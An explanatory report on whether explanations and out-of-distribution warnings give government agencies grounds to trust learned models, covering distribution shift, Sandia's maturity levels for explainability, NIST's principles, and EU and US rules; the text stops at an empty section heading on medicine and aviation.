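# Explainability and out-of-distribution detection as evidence for trusting learned models in government

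## Learned models, training data and the meaning of credibility

A learned, or data-driven, model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules or equations that somebody wrote down. Government bodies use such models in nuclear security, cyber defence, medicine and aviation, where a wrong output can do great harm. Before relying on a model, officials often ask for two kinds of evidence. One is an explanation of what drove the model's output. The other is a warning when an input is unlike the examples the model learned from, which engineers call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The reasons for wanting either lie in how a model learns and how little an ordinary test can show about it.

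### Fitting a model and testing it

In supervised learning, the most common approach, developers start with a list of input-output pairs, such as emails labelled "spam" or "legitimate". In *SAGE Intrusion Detection System*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, Smith, Acquesta and colleagues (2021) write the pairs as (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and the model as a function f that maps each x to a y. Sandia works for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons. The developers choose a type of model, such as a neural network, and some of its settings. A learning algorithm then searches for the version of f that best fits the recorded pairs.

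An engineering simulation starts from known equations. Smith and colleagues point out that people use a learned model where they lack such equations and expect the model to learn the pattern by itself. The model can then be checked only against data. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, by a committee of the US National Academies (2025), goes further and treats the data as the model's specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety between the known examples depends on the assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two known ones should get an answer between theirs.

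To estimate how the model will do on new cases, developers set aside part of the data before training, usually at random, and count the model's errors on it afterwards. This guards against memorising, since the model never saw those cases. But the held-out cases come from the same sensors, places and months as the training cases. The pattern of inputs and outputs that produced all these cases is called the training distribution, and a held-out score estimates performance only on further cases from that distribution. The belief that operational data will follow the same pattern is usually called the "closed-world assumption", the term used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025).

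Testing on held-out data also fails to reveal a flaw that runs through the whole pool. The National Academies committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If most of the bear photographs in a pool show snow, most of the held-out ones will too, and a system that relies on snow will still score well.

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) uses data from two German mines to measure how much a random split can overstate a model's performance. The models worked out where a person was from small local distortions in the Earth's magnetic field, which a smartphone recorded as the person walked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with a test on phones absent from training, and by 0.41 compared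 with a test on people absent from training. Part of the excess came from leakage, because the software cut each walk into overlapping windows and the random split put near-copies of training examples into the test set.

The team also tested its unchanged models again at one of the mines 34 months later, with a newer phone and a person whose walks were not in the training data. Over 299 repeated trainings, 95 percent of the models reached a precision of at least 0.39, which is 16.5 times the chance level, so they still worked to some degree. Magnetic positioning is a hard case because the signal is barely larger than the sensor's error. The size of the gap will differ elsewhere, but its direction is common. Platte and colleagues cite the WILDS benchmark, ten datasets on which accuracy on familiar data systematically overstated accuracy after natural changes of site, device or time.

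Even on familiar data, a model with a good score can be far less reliable than safety-critical uses require. The National Academies committee reported that the best image classifier on a standard benchmark was 97.0 percent correct as of the end of 2024, whereas a common requirement for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion. Testing alone could hardly show that a system meets this requirement, because 95 percent confidence would take about three billion independent trials without an error.

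### How data drift away from the examples

The simplest change is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the relationship between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast have changed, but a pedestrian should still be labelled as a pedestrian. The cause can be as mundane as a blurred lens, or a software module that uses Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

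Inputs from classes the model was not trained on pose a different problem. For example, a diagnostic system may receive an X-ray that shows a disease absent from its training data. If the system has to choose from its list of known conditions, its answer will be wrong.

Two other changes are harder to see in any single input. In concept shift, the inputs look the same but the correct label changes, for example if a security team starts classifying a previously allowed type of program as hostile. A detector that examines only inputs cannot detect this. The mix of cases can also change without any individual case being unusual. Learning algorithms tend to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so errors rise when the rare cases become common. The National Academies committee describes this happening when a medical imaging system moves from a university hospital to one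 that serves mainly veterans or rural patients.

An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. The term describes the night-time image and the new disease well, but the other two changes poorly.

### Familiar inputs and approved conditions

Safety engineers use the term "operating domain" for the range of conditions in which a system is approved for use. For a driver-assistance system, this might be motorways in daylight and good weather. The operating domain need not match the conditions covered by the training data, though the two are easily confused. The National Academies summary describes the operational domain as "the domain covered by training data", but according to a later chapter, the data may cover parts of the domain poorly.

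Hodge and colleagues keep the two apart. They picture everything a system could possibly meet, inside that the operating domain, and inside the domain the part that the model has actually captured. Their example is a traffic-sign reader in a car for the European market:

- A Chinese sign lies outside the operating domain. The car should not be there, and the safety case makes no promise about what it will do.
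- A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the operating domain but outside what the model has learned. The car has every permission to be on that road.
- A sign may also fall into a gap in the model even though the data were adequate, because the developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score and the model never learned that particular sign.

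The remedy for the Chinese sign is a rule about where the car may drive, for the rare sign it is more images, and for the gap it is better training. Hodge and colleagues also count the gap as out-of-distribution, but comparing the sign in that case with the training data would show nothing unusual about it.

Checking that a system is within its operating domain cannot replace checking for novelty. Many systems work in what the National Academies committee calls open worlds, where new vehicles, objects or diseases appear while the system is well within its approved conditions. The domain check can also fail. Satellite positioning can establish that a car is on a motorway, but if a learned vision model has to judge whether there is fog, its errors can make the check wrong about whether the car should be driving itself.

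### Noise and missing data

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) methods estimate how far a model's output may be wrong. An output can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because relevant data are missing (epistemic uncertainty). The mine study contains both. The magnetic anomalies that mark a location range from about −0.7 to 1.2 microtesla, while the phones' error bounds range from ±0.1 to ±0.45 microtesla. This measurement uncertainty is aleatoric, so more walks with the same phone would not make any single reading less noisy. The uncertainty about a phone not used in training is epistemic, and recordings from that phone would reduce it.

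*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, a Sandia paper by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, distinguishes noise in the data from the model's error in approximating the true function, and both from "distributional uncertainty", the mismatch between the training data and the data the system encounters in use. It also warns that a model can be extremely confident and wrong. A classifier's confidence score therefore doesn't prove that the input resembled the training data.

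### What is different about government data

Many government users cannot respond to a shift by collecting more data, as commercial developers often can. *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative* (Feddema, 2021), a presentation to the US nuclear regulator, lists the laboratory's missions and the data problems of each. The nuclear stockpile programme has very little data for detecting counterfeit and ageing parts. Analysts who look for nuclear proliferation have to extrapolate to cases with no ground truth, meaning no confirmed right answer. In military target recognition, the objects are probably modified or disguised, and the adversary keeps some capabilities and tactics back "exclusively for war". Cyber analysts face many high-stakes transactions a minute in a stream that keeps changing.

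Of these, an adversary undermines a held-out test the most. Ordinary drift occurs regardless of the model, but an adversary has a reason to produce exactly the inputs that the training data lack. Data collected in peacetime also cannot include tactics that nobody has yet used.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023), staff of four US national laboratories, report on a conference session about models that help monitor the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that a representative test set is difficult or impossible to draw when data are sparse, events are rare and subgroups are highly specialised. A random sample of the available data will reflect any biases in how the data were collected. The usual metrics also may not match the decisions that analysts have to make.

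Reusing the test set makes things worse. Developers who have few examples test on the same held-out cases repeatedly, adjusting the model each time, and information about those cases leaks into the design. Suppose the test set contains ten examples of the rare event, and the team tries twenty versions of a detector, each with a true detection rate of 70 percent. If the versions succeed and fail independently, the chance that at least one of them catches nine or ten of the examples is about 96 percent. The team will keep that version and expect it to catch 90 percent or more of future events. Real versions of one model resemble each other, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but the test result would still tend to be too high.

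Anderson and colleagues do not measure the inflation in nonproliferation work, so evidence for its size has to come from other fields, such as the mine study. The problem is general, and the review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) also lists random splits that give optimistic results and overfitting through repeated use of the test set. The safeguards it collects include splitting data by date and tuning on a separate dataset. These help when there are enough data to divide, but a handful of rare events may be too few. Even a clean test becomes outdated as data and concepts drift after deployment, so someone has to keep re-evaluating the model.

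### Kinds of explanation

If a test score is weak evidence of how a model will perform in unfamiliar conditions, an evaluator can examine how the model reaches its outputs. *Assessing the Accuracy of ML Explanations for Model Credibility* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2020) notes that the field has no settled definition of an explanation. Its main distinctions are stable, however. A local explanation concerns one output, such as why the model flagged a particular file, while a global explanation concerns the whole model, such as which properties of files it generally relies on.

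The other distinction is between interpretable models and post hoc explanations. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output; linear regression and shallow decision trees are the standard examples. Most neural networks are far too complex for that, so users have to rely on a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training. The procedure may alter the inputs and record how the output changes, or fit a simpler model that imitates the complex one. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a post hoc explanation is an approximation of the model, and the approximation may be poor.

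### Trust, trustworthiness and credibility

Discussions of AI in government use "trust" to mean several different things. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) defines the terms that Sandia has adopted. Trust is a state of the decision maker, who trusts a model when its outputs enter into the decision. A model is trustworthy when its biases are known and accounted for and people can establish how to interpret or explain it. Credibility is the underlying technical basis, which consists of documented evidence that a prediction deserves belief for a stated use.

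A credible model can become trustworthy, and a trustworthy model may earn trust, but trust in a model does not show that it is trustworthy or credible. An official can come to rely on a model because it is convenient, has a polished display or has been right so far, and none of these reasons adds to the evidence.

The idea of credibility comes from computer simulation. The nuclear weapons laboratories have more than twenty years of practice in assembling evidence that a simulation is credible and judging whether that evidence is mature enough for the stakes. Some of this practice carries over easily to learned models. Validation still means comparing predictions with reality, and uncertainty still has to be estimated. Verification is harder to carry over because it means checking that the code solves the equations correctly, and a learned model has no equations to solve. Some of the assurance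 that verification would provide therefore has to come from the data. An article in Sandia News accordingly puts the credibility of the training, test and validation data before any claim about the model.

Explanations need the same scrutiny as the models they describe, as a case in the paper by Anderson and colleagues shows. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were classifying spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a signal change over time. Experts expected a good model to concentrate on vertical stripes, and some of the explanations highlighted them. When the researchers looked more closely, they found that the model had classified those spectrograms as "curtains", because it had learned from everyday photographs and had not yet been adapted to the task.

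## The case for requiring explanations and out-of-distribution warnings

Engineers who review a physics simulation can check its equations, its code and its numerical error as well as its predictions. A learned model gives them much less to check. Supporters of explanations and out-of-distribution warnings argue that these can supply part of the missing evidence.

### What a reviewer can check

*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) describes how analysts build evidence that a simulation's result is sound. In code verification, they run the program on problems with known, highly accurate solutions. In solution verification, they estimate the error that comes from solving the equations only approximately, and check for human mistakes, such as using the wrong input file. The remaining evidence comes from comparing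 the simulation with experiments (validation) and quantifying the uncertainty in its results.

Validation depends on verification, because a program with a bug can match an experiment if the bug happens to offset a mistake in the physics. That match doesn't indicate whether the program will match the next experiment. Sound equations also give analysts grounds to extrapolate beyond their tests, since conservation of energy, for example, holds at untested temperatures.

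A purely learned model has no such equations. Programmers can test the training software, but even flawless software will learn the wrong thing from misleading data. The universal approximation theorem comes closest to a theoretical guarantee. It shows that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function to any desired accuracy. Acquesta points out that this is not enough in practice, because training can get stuck on a poor fit. The theorem also does not guarantee that the data contain the right pattern.

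A good test score therefore leaves two reasons to doubt a model. The score may depend on an accident of the data, like the snow in the bear photographs, which an explanation could expose. Or the case at hand may be unlike the test cases, and an OOD detector could warn of that.

Explanation is a looser check than verification, which tests whether code reproduces the known answer to a benchmark problem. A reviewer reading an explanation usually has to judge whether the relationships in it look scientifically reasonable, and the explanation may misdescribe the model.

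### The Predictive Capability Maturity Model

Oberkampf and colleagues wrote their 2007 report to give decision makers a standard way to see how much a simulation has been checked. Their Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) is a table with six elements as rows and four levels of maturity, 0 to 3, as columns. Sandia National Laboratories has since adapted the elements to learned models used in science and engineering. The table below compares the 2007 elements with the version in Sandia's *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*.

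| Element for a simulation | Counterpart for a learned model | Question about the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Data representation | Do the data represent the relevant population? |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Domain awareness | Which physical phenomena must the model preserve, and does it? |
| Code verification | Code correctness | Is the software of assured quality? |
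| Solution verification | Solution explainability | Can the model's customers get an explanation of its solutions? |
| Model validation | Validation | Do predictions agree with true answers kept out of training? |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Uncertainty quantification | Which sources of uncertainty can the team reduce, and which must it live with? |

The table has a row for explanation but none for out-of-distribution detection. The data row comes closest, but it covers the datasets developers use to build and check the model, whereas a detector examines each new input during use. Acquesta does list "data coverage & extrapolation" among the capabilities that trusted AI needs.

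The levels run from personal judgement to formal, independently reviewed evidence. Level 0 commonly suits low-stakes work such as a scoping study, and level 1 suits preliminary design. Levels 2 and 3 are both for high-consequence systems. At level 2, the simulation supports a decision that also has other evidence behind it, while at level 3 the decision rests mainly on the simulation, as when an agency certifies a weapon component without testing the complete system.

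In the 2007 report, consequence and reliance determine only which level is appropriate, though later Sandia presentations describe them as determining the level itself. The score depends on the evidence. Oberkampf and colleagues deliberately left risk out of it because risk takes substantial resources to estimate and tolerance for it varies among officials. A project first determines the level it has reached, then compares that with the level it needs. Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, recommend using the gap to decide where to spend effort.

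A model's score can rise without the model becoming more accurate. Suppose a team that had ignored uncertainty varies the strength of the welds in its simulation and finds that the predictions change a great deal. The simulation's score for uncertainty quantification rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are no better, but the decision maker now knows that they depend on the strength of the welds.

A purely learned model scores poorly under the 2007 rules however well it predicts. It gets 0 for physics, as does any model that consists entirely of statistical fits to data. Another rule limits the scores for validation and uncertainty quantification to two levels above the weaker of the two verification scores. If an assessor gives a learned model 0 for solution verification because it has no equations to solve, the model cannot score above 2 for validation, even if it performs flawlessly in tests.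 Replacing solution verification with explainability makes a higher score possible, so much depends on how strictly assessors grade explanations.

### Sandia's levels for explanations

Goode and colleagues proposed a grading scheme in August 2024. It splits explainability into four rows.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | No need to justify a black box | Partial answer to why a more complex model is better | Full answer | Rigorous answer |
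| Explanations | None | Some, local or global | Local and global, and assessed | Local and global, comprehensively applied and assessed |
| Review | Judgement only | Informal, inside the institution | Formal and independent, inside the institution | Independent, outside the institution |
| Assumption that the model uses scientifically reasonable relationships | Relied on | Many strong assumptions | Some assumptions | No significant assumptions |

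Under the first row, a team may use a black-box model but must give a reason for using it. Some researchers would require models that people can read directly.

In the second row, the largest step is from level 1, where a team can run an explanation tool and present whatever it produces, to level 2, where it also has to test whether the explanations are accurate. The review row follows the PCMM closely.

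The last row depends on the second, as Goode and colleagues acknowledge. A team needs sound evidence of which relationships its model uses before it can stop assuming that they are sensible. A false but plausible explanation would raise the score in the last row without justification.

A hypothetical neural network reads the energies of gamma rays from shipping containers and flags possible smuggled uranium. (Sandia wrote the levels for models that replace, complement or imitate simulations, and has left open whether they suit other learned models.) At level 0, a researcher uses the network to pick which archived recordings to study first. Nobody has to justify choosing a neural network or explain its outputs. The researcher assumes that it responds to uranium, and a mistake would waste an afternoon.

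At level 3, a port clears or stops containers on the network's output alone. The developers have to show rigorously why the network is better than a simple program that looks for peaks at known energies. They must provide a global explanation of which energies the network generally relies on and local explanations for individual containers, and test both for accuracy. Experts from outside the institution then review the work. They would expect the network to rely on energies near 186 kiloelectronvolts, where uranium-235 emits strongly. If it relied instead on the emission line of caesium-137, a common calibration source, it might have learned to recognise recordings from a particular test site.

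None of the four rows would require a warning when a container arrives with a type of shielding that was not in the training data, so evidence that such a warning would be given has to come from another part of the assessment.

The scheme also doesn't define "rigorously" or "comprehensively", so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a team had reached level 3, the top level. Some of this vagueness is deliberate, since the PCMM measures whether a team has met a requirement and leaves the method open. But Goode and colleagues list the lack of agreed standards for explainability and the lack of attention to assessing explanations among their unsolved problems.

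The latest public version appears to be a March 2025 poster by Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*. It still labels the levels "current state" and names new ways of assessing explanations as the next task. A subcommittee of the engineering society ASME is working on the wider problem by writing a credibility framework for learned models. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* lists the vast range of fields that one framework would have to cover as one of the difficulties. GW Engineering's *New Research Outlines Recommendations for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) announced a journal paper on verification and validation that recommends, among other things, comparing a learned model with alternatives and explaining it.

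### How the demand arose

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made explanation a government research priority with its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme funded methods meant to help users understand learned models and trust them to the right degree.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's office for nonproliferation research held a workshop on explainability on 15 and 16 September 2020, the first in a series on detecting the spread of nuclear weapons. Borders, Glenski and colleagues (2021) report in *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* that more than 170 people attended. One lesson they took from it was that the end use should drive the choice of method. The agency's *Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection* (2021) lists explainability and robust models among five research areas.

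Officials and scientists gave two reasons for wanting explanations, and one was to get AI systems adopted. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the National Security Commission on AI warned in 2021 that systems seen as unreliable would "stall out" because leaders would not adopt them and operators would mistrust them. A false explanation would address this concern as well as a true one if people found it persuasive.

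The other reason is credibility. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Explainable AI* (2021), the scientist Mark Greaves compares predicting whether a shopper will buy a lawn mower with predicting whether a country is ready to build a nuclear weapon. Data on nuclear programs is sparse compared with the retailer's massive data, and a mistake could be grave, whereas a wrong product recommendation does little harm. Greaves wants explanations so that people can check the system's conclusions and use their own expertise to correct for gaps in its training data. This only works if the explanations are accurate and the experts' corrections improve on the model's conclusions.

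### The argument that accuracy is enough

Critics of mandatory explanation argue that careful outcome testing can justify using an unexplained model, just as trials justify using drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years, and how it works is still uncertain.

They add that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this would stop the disease returning, until a series of trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. The researchers stopped the trial early because those people were getting more lung cancer, and dying more often, than the comparison group. About half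 of the drugs that enter the last stage of trials fail, although each had a scientific rationale. If experts are so often wrong about what should work, their approval of a model's reasoning is weak evidence too.

Requiring explanations can also lead to deaths. If a hospital rejects an accurate black box for a simpler model that misses more tumours, some patients will go undiagnosed. Users may also mistake a list of influential features for a list of causes and act on it.

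Both sides cite a well-known case in which a neural network for predicting pneumonia deaths rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. Supporters of interpretable models see the low rating as a dangerous error that a readable model would expose. Critics reply that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care. They argue that it would mislead only someone who used it to decide who needs intensive care, and that the remedy is to restrict a model to the exact use for which it has passed a test.

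The critics are right about the remedy, but an ordinary held-out test wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care. To find it, someone had to examine what the model had learned or run a trial that used its scores to decide who got a bed. Inspecting the model is much cheaper and puts no patients at risk.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a black box, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. These benefits can be measured, so experiments could settle part of the disagreement over whether such explanations are useful.

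The argument from accuracy is much weaker against OOD warnings than against explanations. Its supporters want developers to test a model on varied datasets, find the conditions in which it becomes inaccurate, and limit its use accordingly. Those limits only work if someone notices when a case falls outside them. A doctor can compare a patient with the people in a drug trial, at least by age and other illnesses, but a person looking at a gamma-ray recording or a computer file may not be able to tell whether it resembles the training data.

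### Missions that cannot run the trials

Outcome testing needs enough cases, and the cases have to be representative. Nuclear proliferation meets neither condition. About ten countries have built nuclear weapons. Suppose a model correctly identified ten out of ten past programmes, none of which it had seen in training. A model with a true detection rate of only 74 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of the same perfect score (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, that the model misses about one programme in four. Showing a detection rate of at least 99 percent at the same confidence would take 299 cases without a miss. A drug trial can recruit that many patients, but there have not been that many nuclear weapons programmes.

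Even this calculation assumes that future programmes will resemble past ones. Borders and colleagues report that Angela Sheffield, who managed the agency's data science research, thinks this assumption does not hold. Developers can add simulated data or stage experiments that imitate the activity they want to detect, but these cannot cover every route to a weapon and will differ from real operations.

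The comparison with medicine therefore doesn't hold for rare events. Explanations won't necessarily help with them, because an explanation is only as useful as the knowledge experts can check it against. Structural engineers can check an explanation against their own calculations of how a bridge will carry a load, but doctors often don't know the mechanism of a disease, so they have less to check an explanation against.

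In nuclear work, experts can check a model's explanation against strong theory for some problems but not others. An article from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2021) describes how the scientist Emily Mace judges whether a signal comes from cosmic rays, electrical noise, radon or an unknown radioactive source from traits such as the pulse's shape, timing and duration. If an explanation showed that a model relied on something else, Mace could see that the model needed investigation. When a model infers a government's intentions from published text, analysts have no comparably strong theory of which words should count, so they could easily accept a plausible explanation that is wrong.

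### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Neither explanations nor out-of-distribution (OOD) warnings are sufficient grounds for trusting a model. An accurate explanation might show that the uranium detector relies on energies near 186 kiloelectronvolts, as physicists would expect. But radium-226 emits at almost the same energy and occurs naturally in some ordinary cargo, so the detector could still raise many false alarms. Only tests on such cargo would show how often. Kitware's *Advancing Trustworthy AI* names the insufficiency of explainability as a key theme of a symposium that the company helped to organise. The absence of an OOD warning doesn't prove that an answer is correct either, since models also make mistakes on familiar inputs.

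Whether an explanation is necessary depends on what other evidence exists. A hospital doesn't need one if it can run a large, representative trial of a model in its intended use, though an explanation may still help the developers find faults. Where no such trial is possible, reviewers need another reason to believe that the model has learned something real. Explanations can provide one if the science is strong, and so can known physics built into the model or an independent check of every alert. The panel at the agency's second workshop, in February 2021, expected that decisions would never rest solely on an algorithm's output. If that holds in practice, many nonproliferation models would need level 2 evidence rather than level 3.

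The case for checking that an input belongs to the tested range is more general, because every test result applies only to a limited range of inputs. An OOD detector is one way to check, but a factory that controls its lighting, cameras and parts can instead keep unfamiliar inputs from reaching the model. Agencies that watch adversaries or the open world don't have that control, so an automatic warning is much harder for them to replace.

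The right response to a warning may depend on the application. A hospital can disregard the model's answer and send an unfamiliar scan to a radiologist. In proliferation detection, Sheffield wants systems that find indicators absent from the training data, so an unfamiliar input may be what the agency is looking for. An analyst who discarded every flagged case could lose the most valuable ones.

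## What government rules and standards ask for

Few of these arguments have become binding rules. Laws that require explanations mostly protect people affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant whom a bank turns down. Rules for safety-critical and national security systems mostly require testing and monitoring, and leave the method to the agency. Explicit requests for a system to recognise unfamiliar inputs appear mainly in non-binding guidance.

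### NIST's four principles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, brought the two tools together in one definition. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that an explainable system should meet four principles:

- Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or for how it works.
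- Meaningful: the intended users can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced an output, or how the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a system could meet it with false or unreadable reasons. The meaningful and accuracy principles set that standard, but they can conflict. A complete record of a neural network's arithmetic would be accurate but useless to a doctor, while a one-line summary might be clear but leave out most of what happened. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish whether an explanation correctly reports the model's reasons from whether the decision is correct, since either can be true without the other.

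NIST's "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" illustrates knowledge limits with a program that identifies birds. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the input is outside the program's domain. If the picture shows a bird but is badly blurred, the program's confidence may fall below its threshold. In both cases the program should decline to name a species and should give the reason, which counts as an explanation.

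These two cases need different checks. A program trained only on birds may label the apple a robin with high confidence, so a confidence threshold might not catch the error. Catching it requires an out-of-distribution detector or some other check on the input.

Phillips and colleagues connect the principles to the US Federal Reserve's account of model risk, which attributes this risk mainly to errors in a model and to using it wrongly or beyond its limits. They also warn that someone who collects enough explanations may be able to reconstruct a company's proprietary design or find the system's weak points, and that descriptions of the system's limits add to what that person can learn. This matters more for a government with adversaries. For example, if a customs agency revealed which kinds of cargo its detector could not recognise, smugglers would know which kinds to use.

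The principles are not binding, and they apply only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable. Phillips and colleagues accept that some systems may not need explanations, so an agency has to consult other sources to find out whether it must provide them.

NIST kept both ideas in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. Under the framework, organisations should explain and validate their models, document the limits of a system's knowledge, and show that the system can fail safely if it operates beyond those limits. The National Academies committee expects developers to start from such general techniques, but doubts that they are enough when a learned model is part of a safety system.

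### Laws that give people a right to reasons

Phillips and colleagues name two laws under which explanations may be compulsory. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit score must disclose the score and the main factors that counted against them. Article 13 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic involved in decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects.

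The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, providers must make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires them to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations and notice anomalies and unexpected performance. A provider might use feature attributions to help meet Article 13 and an OOD detector to help meet Article 14, but neither article requires a particular technique.

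Under Article 86, a person seriously harmed by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply, and the Act as a whole excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The right therefore does not cover much of the work in which a wrong output could do the greatest harm.

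Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that this regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those used in policing, border control and public benefits. *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, by the trade association Leaseurope, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products.

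### US civilian agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. It issued the current rules in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). OMB had listed no replacement as of July 2026.

The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that medical diagnosis and the safety functions of critical infrastructure fall into this class. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

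- test the system before deployment;
- assess its impact, including the quality of the data, and have someone in the agency who did not work on it review the assessment;
- monitor it in operation;
- train its operators to interpret and act on its output;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal;
- let users and the public send feedback.

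Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices. They must stop any use that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver or the use is a small pilot.

The list includes neither explanations nor OOD detection. The memorandum allows black-box models, since an agency without access to a model's code or data can test it by sending queries and observing the outputs. The practice closest to OOD detection is monitoring, which agencies must design to detect "unforeseen circumstances" and changes in the context of use or the data.

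Suppose a veterans' hospital uses a model to decide which chest scans a radiologist should read first. The memorandum would permit the hospital either to check a sample of the model's rankings against radiologists' findings every month or to use a detector that scores every scan. If a new scanner made the model less accurate, the monthly check might take several weeks to reveal the problem, while the detector might raise a warning on the first day.

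M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), the Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10, so descriptions of agency requirements based on the 2024 memorandum are out of date.

The 2025 memorandum also has large gaps in coverage. It does not apply to AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow its practices for high-impact AI. Its definition of an agency excludes government-owned laboratories that contractors run for defence research, such as Sandia.

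Contracts may create a more direct duty to explain. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, drafted a clause for AI contracts in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to a law firm's analysis, Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean for Your GSA Schedule Contract* (2026), the March draft required contractors to give the government a summary of all intermediate steps between input and output, the system's methods of retrieving data, and the rationale behind its decisions.

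In August, the trade association CGP (2026) objected that most contractors build on or use other companies' language models and cannot compel those companies to disclose intermediate steps in the detail the clause required. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that GSA had made some of the changes industry groups wanted and would bring the revised clause into effect on 19 October. A contractor's duty now depends on the revised clause, not the March draft.

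### National security agencies

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) sets AI policy for the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It replaces a memorandum from the previous administration. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum does not mention explanations or OOD detection.

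Its definition of robustness differs from NIST's principle of knowledge limits. A robust system maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas NIST would have a system stop at the edge of those conditions. If fog obscures a drone camera's view, for example, a system that follows NIST's principle would decline to identify a vehicle, while a robust one would still identify it reasonably well. Commanders have good reason to want the robust system, but developers cannot test every condition in advance, so they would still need a way to tell when performance had fallen too far.

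An OOD detector could help with controllability, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Agencies are free to monitor in other ways.

The White House memorandum left the details to later documents. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the directive on autonomous weapons. Officials had the same 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems, which should match the civilian rules where appropriate, and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluation. Some details may stay secret, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex and for testing methods at different levels of classification.

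### Medicine and aviation

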